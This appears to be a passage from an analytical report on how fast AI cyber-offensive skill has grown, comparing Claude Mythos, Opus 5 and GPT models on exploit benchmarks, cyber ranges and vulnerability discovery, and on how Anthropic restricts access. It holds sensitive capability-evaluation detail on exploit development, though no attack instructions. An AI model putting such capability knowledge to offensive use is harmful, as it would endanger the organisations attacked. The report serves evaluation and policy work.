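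Models score high on the weaker scale if they are good at acting over many steps, for instance as an office worker in a simulated company, and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the scale "Claudiness". This profile matches Anthropic's known emphasis on coding agents, and Epoch AI suspects that it is deliberate.

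Epoch AI explains why a large general factor is not decisive evidence for general progress. One underlying ability might improve everything when it rises. Alternatively, developers might work on many separate abilities because customers want models that can do all of them, which is a form of the demand-led explanation. If a company had separate teams for law, code and mathematics, and all of them made progress every year, its models' scores would show the same correlations as those of a company that had found a single way to make models cleverer.

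The general factor probably looks larger than it is, for two reasons. Old models do worse than new ones at almost everything, so including models from a wide range of dates pushes the correlations up. Many models also lack scores on many of the tests, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with the scores of similar models, which may make the data look more regular. Other researchers have found different numbers of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a study by Burnell and colleagues (2023), which found three, with one by Ilic (2023), which found one.

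WeirdML V2, the remaining measure in Epoch AI's acceleration report, tests models on writing code for unusual machine-learning problems, with five attempts and no outside tools. A computer can score it easily, but it resembles nothing developers were concentrating on. Progress was steady and showed no sign of speeding up when reasoning models arrived. So a skill that nobody targeted kept improving, as expected from general progress, but without the acceleration seen in targeted skills. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data, so it could have missed a modest acceleration.

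Claude's profile allows a rough estimate of how much a developer's priorities matter. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, on the same scale as its general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). These indices can show that a particular model is unusually good at mathematics or coding, but not whether mathematics improved faster than coding over the years, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace.

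On Epoch AI's index in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a general score of 166, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Fable 5.1 had a general score of 164 but scored 167 in software engineering. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra the best model for software engineering to date, which these scores don't support. According to Epoch AI, the best general score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, Fable 5.1's 3-point lead in software engineering equals two to three months of general progress.

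A lead of that size matters a lot to a company selling coding tools, but it is small compared with what every leading developer gains in a year. It also may not last. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that the gap between Claude's mathematics score and its general score had shrunk to a point or less in Opus 4.6 and 4.7. This agrees with Raman and colleagues' finding that developers gain most where they were weak. By June, Anthropic's Fable 5 led the corrected FrontierMath. Anthropic's customers mostly pay for things other than mathematics, so their demand probably doesn't explain the catch-up.

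### How fast cyber skill has grown

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's 50%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. The tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. To set task lengths, AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

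In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Over 15 months, the horizon would grow 3.7 times at the first rate and about 9 times at the second. Leaving out any single model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A separate study by the safety research firm Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

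Two models then went well beyond AISI's trend. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed soon afterwards. AISI had limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a small budget for recent models, so that results would be comparable over time. Even so, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks lasting eight hours or more, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of them. Without the limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. AISI didn't know whether the two models marked a faster trend or an isolated jump.

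Models had more room to improve on the simulated networks, called cyber ranges. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. No model had finished it before Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the first version AISI tested finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

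A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be luck. The later Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a range based on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-protected company.

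GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored almost the same on AISI's separate expert-level tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, compared with 52.4% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4. AISI's first report had given Mythos Preview 73%, so that model's score changed by more than the gap between the two models.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and compares each model with the trend since early 2025. The released version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people saw no difference between the two models because they looked at an earlier version of Mythos Preview or at tests on which both models scored near the maximum.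 Newer tests of exploit development, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, did show a difference.

The index mostly measures exploit development. For vulnerability discovery, Epoch AI found no test on source code that left room for higher scores. Organisations that used Mythos Preview reported many more flaws, but they had also started spending much more on looking for them. The security start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The 7-month lead therefore may not extend to every part of cyber work.

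Progress has continued since. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, reports that Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts at long attack scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI lists 29.2% for Mythos Preview on the same test. But Astra barely improved on its predecessor at evading detection, scoring 52% against 51%. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5%. Because the model might have read about the benchmark's old security flaws in training, OpenAI also built a version of the benchmark from flaws dated June to August 2026.

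### Cyber compared with coding

From late 2024 to February 2026, AI cyber and coding skills improved at nearly the same rate. AISI calculated from METR's results that the 80% time horizon for software was doubling every 4.2 months, compared with 4.7 months for its own cyber tasks. As far as outsiders can tell, coding brought in far more money over this period, so if demand alone set the pace, we would expect a wider gap.

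The match is less informative than it looks, because METR's tasks include some cybersecurity. The testing conditions also differed, since METR gave models enough computing for their scores to level off, while AISI kept to its token limit. But the two skills overlap so much that similar rates are unsurprising. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI has suggested that cyber skill may be a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If so, it could keep rising quickly regardless of what developers decide about cyber training.

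In spring 2026 the software and cyber trends appeared to separate. Including Mythos Preview shortened the software doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.0, but the model far exceeded the cyber trend. That might mean Anthropic had trained it specifically on security tasks.

A general improvement could also produce a jump on the cyber ranges, because an attack fails if any necessary step fails. Suppose the 32 steps in The Last Ones succeed or fail independently. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would finish the attack in 19% of attempts, and one that gets each right 98% of the time would finish it in 52%. Real attacks allow retries and their steps aren't independent, so these numbers only illustrate how a small gain in reliability can look like a sudden new ability.

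The same gain in reliability should also have lengthened the software horizon, and perhaps it did. METR's software tests had few tasks long enough to measure the newest models, so a jump in coding as large as the one in cyber might not have shown up.

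## Cyber skill in models trained with and without cyber tasks

The jump in cyber scores in spring 2026 could have come from training on security tasks or from a general gain in reliability. Anthropic has published just enough about how it trained a few of its models to compare these explanations. In 2025 it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on defensive security tasks. In April 2026 it said that Claude Mythos Preview's skill at attacks was a side effect of other improvements. It then tried to limit that skill in Claude Opus 4.7, and left security tasks out of the training for Claude Opus 5, which it released in July.

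In a controlled experiment, Anthropic would train the same model twice, once with security tasks and once without. These models are the closest public approximation, but they also differ in age, in the rest of their training and probably in size, so any difference in their cyber skill could have several causes.

### What coding and security work share

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe putting a program and its source code in an isolated container, starting Claude Code and asking the model to find a security vulnerability. The model typically read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, added debugging code if needed, and wrote a report. Finding out why an invoicing program charges tax twice takes much the same reading, debugging, use of tools and persistence.

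A programmer repairing invoicing software mostly cares about the orders customers actually place, while someone looking for security flaws tries input that no sensible customer would send. Mythos Preview found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that people and automated tests had missed for 16 years. The flaw causes trouble only when a single video frame contains tens of thousands of separate pieces, and real frames contain a handful.

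Exploit development also requires knowledge that ordinary programmers rarely need. An attacker must understand how a program arranges its memory and what defences surround it, and often has to combine several small weaknesses. If the source code is secret, the attacker must also reverse engineer the program, which means working out what it does from the compiled version. Anthropic says that scarce reverse-engineering expertise used to limit exploit development more than any other part of an attack on recently patched software. Repairing invoicing software gives a model little practice at any of this. One would therefore expect vulnerability discovery to come with coding skill, but exploit development to need its own training.

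Finding flaws and exploiting them are both easy to check. Standard tools detect when a program misuses its memory, and all 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 found and Anthropic sent to Firefox's developers were real. To check an exploit, a grader can hide a secret that the model can read only by taking control of the program. If models are worse at exploitation than at discovery, a difference in ease of checking is probably not the reason. Repairs are harder to grade because a good repair must leave everything else working and several different repairs may be correct.

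### Sonnet 4.5 and defensive training

Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports that until 2025, Claude's ability to find and exploit software flaws was a by-product of making a generally useful assistant. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic assigned a small research team to improve three skills: finding flaws in code, repairing them, and testing simulated security systems for weaknesses. The team avoided work that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploitation and writing malware.

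Anthropic said it took on the project because the need was urgent. It had caught criminals and spies using Claude, and it did not want to rely on general progress to equip defenders. Anthropic did not give sales as a reason, though defenders are also customers, and security companies including HackerOne and CrowdStrike tried the model on their own work before its release.

On Cybench, a set of puzzles from security competitions, Sonnet 4.5 did better with one attempt at each puzzle than Opus 4.1 did with ten, although Opus 4.1 was more expensive and only two months older. With ten attempts, Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the puzzles, compared with 35.9% for Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025. In CyberGym, a test on real open-source software, Sonnet 4.5 found previously unknown flaws in 5% of projects at the first attempt, compared with about 2% for Sonnet 4. With 30 attempts per project, Sonnet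 4.5 found them in over 33%.

Targeted training is a plausible reason for a cheaper model to overtake a more expensive one this quickly, but Sonnet 4.5 was also newer and had improved in other ways. All the comparisons were with older models, not with a version of Sonnet 4.5 that had skipped the security training. Some Cybench puzzles also reward breaking into systems, which the team had not set out to teach. Either the defensive training also improved attack skills, or general progress improved both attack and defense.

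In an early experiment on repairing flaws, Claude judged 15% of Sonnet 4.5's repairs equivalent to those people had written. Anthropic took this as a sign that Claude gains cyber skills as it improves in general, and that focused research could add to those skills.

### Mythos Preview and the "downstream consequence" claim

Six months later, Mythos Preview was far better at exploitation than any earlier Claude model. In tests on flaws in Firefox 147, Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in another 29 attempts. When Carlini and colleagues ran their models on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, and Opus 4.6 took full control of none. A month earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws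 than at exploiting them.

Carlini and colleagues write that they did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find or exploit software flaws. They say these capabilities "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and that the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws. If they are right, training on other tasks can greatly improve a model's ability to exploit flaws as well as find them.

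Mythos Preview was much better at coding than Opus 4.6, scoring 77.8% to the older model's 53.4% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview attributes the model's overall gains to specific advances by the company's human researchers, but Anthropic keeps the details secret. This broad improvement could have raised the model's cyber skill too.

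However, the claim rules out a deliberate programme of attack training but not all security training, because "these capabilities" follows a passage mostly about exploitation. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 to find and repair flaws half a year earlier. It could have given Mythos Preview similar tasks and still truthfully said that it had not explicitly trained the model to build exploits.

Anthropic also has an interest in this account. If strong coding models acquire the skill without anyone intending it, rival developers' models will soon have it too, which supports the same post's call for urgent defensive work. If the skill had come from targeted training, people might ask why the company had taught it to its models. This interest is no reason to think the claim is false, but nobody outside Anthropic can check it against a list of training tasks.

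Almost all of the 181 Firefox exploits also relied on the same two flaws, whichever crash the model had started from. When Anthropic repeated the test without those flaws, 4.4% of attempts ended in a full exploit, although 85.2% still made some progress, according to hugobowne's *Firefox 147*, a transcription of the system card's charts. Mythos Preview very reliably recognised and used the most favourable flaws, but it could seldom finish an exploit without them.

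### Opus 4.7 and the attempt to reduce cyber skill

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 about a week after it announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, that is, to lower them more than its other skills. It did not claim in that statement that these efforts succeeded.

Whether such an attempt can work depends on which abilities the developer tries to remove. If Anthropic had weakened the model's ability to trace strange input through unfamiliar code, it would have made the product worse for its paying coding customers. Few of those customers need specialised knowledge of how to defeat a browser's defences, so that would be a better target. Reducing a model's skill at exploiting vulnerabilities should therefore be easier, and do less commercial damage, than reducing its skill at finding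 them.

Coding skill did not visibly decline. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro, almost 11 points more than Opus 4.6. It might have scored higher without the intervention, but there is no published version without it to compare.

The evidence on cyber skill is thin. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude models on simulated copies of 12 smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Attackers had exploited the real contracts in 2026, after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12. Opus 4.7 was the only other model to exploit one of the harder contracts, which Opus 4.6 could not exploit. So Anthropic had evidently not removed the ability to build exploits, at least for this kind of software.

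One contract can't show how strong Opus 4.7 would have been without the attempted reduction. Even a substantial reduction could have left the model ahead of its predecessor, because so much else had improved. To measure the effect, Anthropic would have to publish results for two versions of Opus 4.7 that differed only in this part of their training.

### Opus 5, trained without cyber tasks

Opus 4.8 followed in May 2026. Anthropic (2026) judged that its overall capabilities did not exceed Mythos Preview's. In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners and Fable 5, the same model with extra safeguards, to the public. Opus 5 came out in July as a cheaper alternative to Fable 5.

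Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 states, "We did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks", which is more definite than the statement about Mythos Preview. Anthropic adds that any cyber skill the model shows probably comes from general improvement. The quoted statement covers defensive tasks as well as offensive ones, while SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* says only that Anthropic avoided training the model directly on offensive tasks.

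Even if the broader statement is true, Opus 5 must have learned something about security. Its training text ran to May 2026 and came partly from the public internet, where researchers publish detailed accounts of flaws. The training data also included synthetic data from other models, which may have passed on some of what those models knew. And a large collection of ordinary bug fixes is bound to include some repairs of security flaws. All of this is consistent with the statement because it includes the word "deliberately", so Opus 5 is best understood as a model with no intentional training on cyber tasks.

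The table compares Opus 5 with three other Claude models, all tested without the safeguards that normally block cyber requests. The figures come from the system cards for Opus 5 and Mythos 5. The last column gives Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 as a share of Mythos 5's improvement over Opus 4.8.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Share of distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
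| OSS-Fuzz: targets with some success | 61.5% (or 38.5%) | 79.4% | 76.7% | 80.0% | 97% or more |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with the top score | 0 | 4 | 12 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox 147: working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 177 | 221 | 55% |
| ExploitBench: average steps completed, out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 9.90 | 10.80 | 87% |
| ExploitBench: full exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | – | 132 | 75% |
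| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | – | 47.0% | 41% |

The OSS-Fuzz test uses about 830 starting points in open-source software. The model gets a fully patched program with no hint about where a flaw might be. Scores range from 0.2 for a crash to 1 for complete control. Opus 5 had some success almost exactly as often as Mythos 5, but reached the top score on far fewer targets. Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but worse at developing exploits.

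In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 had some success on 61.5% of targets, but the Opus 5 card gives 38.5%. The two figures add up to 100%, so one card may list the failure rate by mistake. If 61.5% is correct, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 at discovery by 18 percentage points, not 41. Results on CyberGym make the higher figure more plausible, because Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.1% of the known flaws there, not far behind Mythos 5's 83.8%.

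Opus 4.8 is also an uncertain baseline for judging the effect of leaving out cyber tasks. Anthropic had tried to lower cyber skill in Opus 4.7, released only six weeks earlier. If some of that effect carried over, Opus 4.8 would have been unusually weak at exploitation, and part of Opus 5's gain would be a recovery of lost skill.

### Whether exploitation needs its own training

Opus 5, which was trained without cyber tasks, matched Anthropic's best model, Mythos 5, at finding flaws but fell well short of it at exploiting them. These results seem to confirm the expected effect of cyber training, but only if Mythos 5 had the training that Opus 5 lacked, which Anthropic has not established. The Mythos 5 card describes the training data in general terms, listing public and private datasets and synthetic data. Its section on cyber capabilities describes tests and safeguards but doesn't state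 whether Anthropic trained the model on cyber tasks.

A comparison with Mythos Preview is more informative, because Anthropic has at least said that it did not explicitly train that model for its attacking skill. Mythos Preview still took full control of 12 OSS-Fuzz targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5, and exploited Firefox in about 71% of attempts, compared with 52% for Opus 5. If Anthropic's account is right, one model can be better at exploitation than another even when neither has had training aimed at it.

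Model size could explain that gap. Mythos models are probably larger than Opus models, and a larger model can retain more specialised knowledge from ordinary training text. Other differences in training could matter too. Anthropic judges Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, although Opus 5 equals or beats Fable 5 on many individual tests.

Opus 5's improvement is even stronger evidence against the idea that exploitation depends on targeted training. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' programs, and divides exploitation into 16 steps that a computer can check. Opus 4.8 completed 2 full exploits in 410 attempts, and Opus 5 completed 99 two months later. Unless Opus 4.8's score was artificially low, a model can gain a great deal of exploitation skill without deliberate cyber training.

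On this test, Opus 5 also slightly exceeded Mythos Preview's average, 15 weeks after Anthropic announced that model. In May, Cheng and colleagues had predicted that models at Mythos Preview's level would become widely available within 6 to 12 months. Opus 5 reached that level sooner by this measure, although it remained behind on Firefox and on complete control of OSS-Fuzz targets. Some of its gain may come from training on text about the flaws, since the V8 flaws are in a public collection and its training data is recent.

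### What the tests can and cannot separate

The contrast between discovery and exploitation partly depends on how Anthropic measures them. In the Firefox test, Anthropic gives the model 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 found earlier, so the model does not have to discover anything. A model earns partial credit if it gains some control over the program. Opus 5 earned at least partial credit in 87.2% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 90%. These rates mainly measure how well a model chooses a promising crash and takes the first steps towards an exploit, although Anthropic cites them as another sign that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities.

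Only the OSS-Fuzz result measures discovery without hints, and Opus 5, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 all scored between 76% and 80% on it. Those scores may be close to the highest achievable on the test. If no current model can find a flaw in the remaining targets, the models would get similar scores even if one was better at finding subtle flaws in less familiar software.

The counts of full takeovers are small, so the difference between the models could be luck. If Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were equally likely to achieve each of the 17 takeovers, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 13 would happen about 5% of the time. The Firefox result is much less likely to be luck, but if both models resemble Mythos Preview, most of their successes came from a very small number of flaws.

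Small differences in reliability also add up over the steps of an exploit, as they do on the cyber ranges. In the Firefox test, 22 of the 172 attempts in which Opus 4.8 made some progress ended in a working exploit, or 13%. The share was 60% for Opus 5 and 98% for Mythos 5. Suppose that a model needs $n$ further steps after its first progress and completes each with probability $q$. The share $c$ that ends in a working exploit is then

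$$c = q^n.$$

If we assume five further steps, the results correspond to a reliability of about 66% per step for Opus 4.8, 90% for Opus 5 and nearly 100% for Mythos 5. Real steps vary in difficulty, but a general improvement that made every step more reliable could still produce most of the pattern. It would also make exploitation appear later than discovery, because discovery requires fewer steps.

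Cheng and colleagues' results on ExploitBench have this staggered form. Every model they tested could trigger the known flaws. Only models from Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress beyond that, and Mythos Preview was the only one that could reliably get past V8's main internal defence. It achieved full control with 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model managed even one with the same software. (Another model did so with two, using its developer's own software.)

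However, reliability alone may not explain the gap in exploitation. If Opus 5 is as good as Fable 5 at many long coding and office tasks, its general reliability should have carried over to exploits. The gap suggests exploitation depends on something those tasks don't exercise, such as detailed knowledge of memory and browser defences. Mythos 5 could have gained this knowledge from cyber tasks or because of its size.

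Giving up too soon does not seem to be the main reason Opus 5 falls short. When Anthropic told models that stopped early on ExploitBench to keep going, Opus 5's average rose only from 9.62 steps to 10.14. Zvi's *Claude Opus 5* notes that on ExploitGym, a larger test of turning known flaws into exploits, Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 when both had two hours but fell behind when both had six. This would fit Opus 5 running out of good ideas on the harder targets, though it could also have used the extra time less well.

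Exploitation skill also varies between developers' models. GPT-5.5 roughly matched Mythos Preview on AISI's expert tasks. On ExploitBench, however, Anthropic reports that GPT-5.5 completed an average of 4.44 steps and Mythos Preview completed 9.90, with both models using the same software from the benchmark's creators. Two models can therefore have similar broad security skill but very different exploitation skill. This comparison can't identify the cause, because OpenAI and Anthropic train their models differently in many respects.

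### Attacks on simulated networks

The gap between Opus 5 and the Mythos models disappeared when AISI tested them on its cyber ranges. An early version of Opus 5 completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, in 8 of 10 attempts. Mythos 5 had completed it in 6 of 10, but the difference could easily be luck. AISI concluded that Opus 5 performed similarly to both Mythos models and could attack small company networks with weak security once it had gained access to them.

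Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23 on Doing Life, a newer range with some basic defences such as anti-virus software. That was one step further than any earlier model, but Opus 5 was less consistent than the Mythos models and completed fewer steps on average. It did not finish Cooling Tower, the industrial range, which only Mythos Preview has completed, but on average it got further there than Mythos 5.

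These results are consistent with the exploit tests because the ranges require different skills. The ranges contain weaknesses common in real companies, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. A model has to notice these weaknesses and combine them over a long attack, but it seldom needs to invent a difficult new exploit. Persistence and skill with tools matter more, and Opus 5 could have gained both from training on ordinary coding and computer work.

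Opus 5 was clearly behind on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which also tests long attacks, completing 33.7% of the challenges compared with 47% for Mythos 5. Irregular's scenarios include simulated employees with varying security awareness and defenders who respond to the model's actions, whereas AISI's ranges have no active defenders. Opus 5 may therefore be weaker at adjusting its plans when someone is working against it. But Anthropic used only nine of Irregular's challenges, so one or two could account for much of the difference.

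The ranges may matter more for safety than the browser tests, because many attackers would be content to target a small company with outdated software. Leaving cyber tasks out of training did not measurably reduce Opus 5's ability to attack that kind of target. It may have had a larger effect on attacks against well-defended software, such as a current web browser, where working exploits are rare and valuable.

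### How much the omission achieved

The evidence supports a large spillover for vulnerability discovery and for attacks on poorly defended networks. On both tasks, a model without deliberate cyber training performed about as well as the best models Anthropic had. In the earlier numerical example, this corresponds to a high value of $s$, the share of coding effort that also improves cyber skill. A developer that stops training on cyber tasks therefore loses little skill at these two.

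The spillover for exploit development is also substantial, judging by ExploitBench, but the other tests suggest that cyber training could add to it, though it is unclear how much. Opus 5 closed between 31% and 87% of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, depending on the measure, and some of the remaining gap is probably due to model size. Even if omitting cyber tasks caused all of the remaining gap, it might have delayed the skill by only some months, given how quickly Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8.

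These findings fit the demand-led explanation only if cyber skill spilled over from the coding that customers paid for. The general-progress explanation fits about as well, because Opus 5 also improved on Opus 4.8 at mathematics, science and office work. To distinguish the two explanations, Anthropic would have to compare a model trained heavily on code with one that had reached the same general ability through other training.

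It would help if Anthropic disclosed even just whether it trained Mythos 5 on cyber tasks. If it left them out, as it did for Opus 5, the gap in exploitation skill between the two models would have to come from size or other training, and omitting cyber tasks would look like a weak way to limit dangerous skill. If it included them, developers would have more reason to think that omitting cyber tasks limits the most specialised part of the skill without making the coding products they sell much worse.

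## Selling, subsidising and restricting cyber skill

A developer that doesn't want its model to help attackers can leave cyber tasks out of training, as Anthropic did with Opus 5, or build the skill and control who uses it, as Anthropic did with its Mythos models. Controlled access turns the skill into a product with its own customers, terms and price, which give some evidence of what the developer hopes to gain.

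### Who may buy what

Claude Security, Anthropic's main security product, scans code for businesses on the Enterprise plan. It lists the flaws it finds, rates their severity and suggests fixes, which a person must approve. Since August 2026 the scans have run on Mythos models, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Customers can't give Mythos their own instructions, so they can't ask it for an exploit. Anthropic reasons that selling the results of a dangerous skill is much safer than selling direct use of it. It is working with other security companies to build Mythos into their products in the same way.

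Some defenders need to use the models directly, for instance to test their own networks by attacking them. In October 2026 Anthropic merged its access schemes into one Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. The terms below come from CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026).

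| Access | Who may have it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| General | Anyone, without Mythos | Finding and fixing flaws in one's own source code |
| Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and proven researchers, after an identity check | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws |
| Red Team | Organisations on a Team or Enterprise plan, after a company check | Authorised attacks and testing of exploits |
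| Specialized | A small group that Anthropic vets together with the US government | Nearly everything, including tests of power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |

OpenAI also vets security researchers and organisations before giving them its less restricted models, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The version of GPT-6 Astra on general sale refuses advanced cyber requests, but OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen these restrictions through its Daybreak programme. By November it had a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, which can find and exploit security flaws, according to a headline in Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Google has a cyber variant of its Gemini Flash model.

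Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists CyScenarioBench scores of 76.3% for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 61% for GPT-6 Cyber. The two developers' scores come from different sets of tasks, so they are a poor basis for comparing the models, but listing them together is a sign that the companies now compete for security customers.

### No extra charge for the dangerous version

Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Their successors both cost $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Security scans use ordinary tokens, with no separate fee. Reclaim Security, a company in the verification programme, described membership as free before the October changes.

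Anthropic is probably not restricting cyber skill in order to charge more for it, since the unrestricted model, Mythos, costs no more than Fable. Anthropic probably earns slightly less on each Mythos token, because it has to pay for the vetting, but it may gain in other ways. A security team that needs Claude Security or the Red Team tier has to buy a business plan, which the rest of the company can then use for coding and office work. Scanning a large codebase also uses a lot of tokens.

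When security work is billed as ordinary tokens, the revenue from it is combined with other revenue, and no large developer seems to report it separately. Outsiders therefore can't compare spending on cyber skill with spending on coding, which makes the demand-led explanation very hard to test in this case.

### What Project Glasswing offered

Anthropic first restricted access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, which it launched on 7 April 2026. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also received Mythos Preview, and Anthropic later added about 150 more. All of these organisations were to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same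 level soon and wanted defenders to have a head start.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million in cash to open-source organisations. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, a scan that reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million costs $375, so $100 million pays for about 267,000 scans. Seven months later, the same scan cost $120 at Mythos 5.2's prices.

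Credits cost a developer less than their face value because it gives away computing rather than cash. They can also bring in business, since an organisation that routinely checks its code with Mythos is likely to keep paying for it. Glasswing's $100 million in credits was a large subsidy for the defenders, but even at face value it was less than 1% of what Anthropic took in during the first half of 2026.

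### Whether the model or the money found the flaws

Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations using Mythos Preview publicly reported. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected these counts to grow because public records lag behind discoveries.

Epoch AI warns that the rise doesn't prove that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. The model came with up to $100 million in credits, and OpenAI's Daybreak added to the spending. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them on the same code. A company that went from checking a quarter of its software each month to checking nearly all of it could record 3.6 times as many flaws without any improvement in the model.

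To separate the effect of a better model from that of more spending, a company would have to run an old model and a new one on the same code with the same budget. Mozilla's experience comes fairly close. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. A difference that large is hard to attribute to spending alone, but the model's contribution can't be calculated without knowing what each search cost.

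The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had the opposite experience. Their code is among the most heavily checked in the world, and they had already run several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

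Epoch AI takes this as a sign that AI was already very good at finding flaws before Mythos. There may also have been few flaws left in curl, in which case even a much better model could not have found many more. Epoch AI thinks the practical advantage of Mythos Preview probably lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better, both of which would save scarce human time.

### Why so few flaws have been repaired

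By late May, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Anthropic and six outside security firms had checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers. They had repaired 75, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

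Businesses did much better at repairing their own code. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, customers used Opus 4.7, the weaker model, to repair over 2,100 flaws. Having people available to make repairs mattered more than the model's skill. The businesses had paid staff who could change the code immediately, whereas many open-source projects rely on volunteers.

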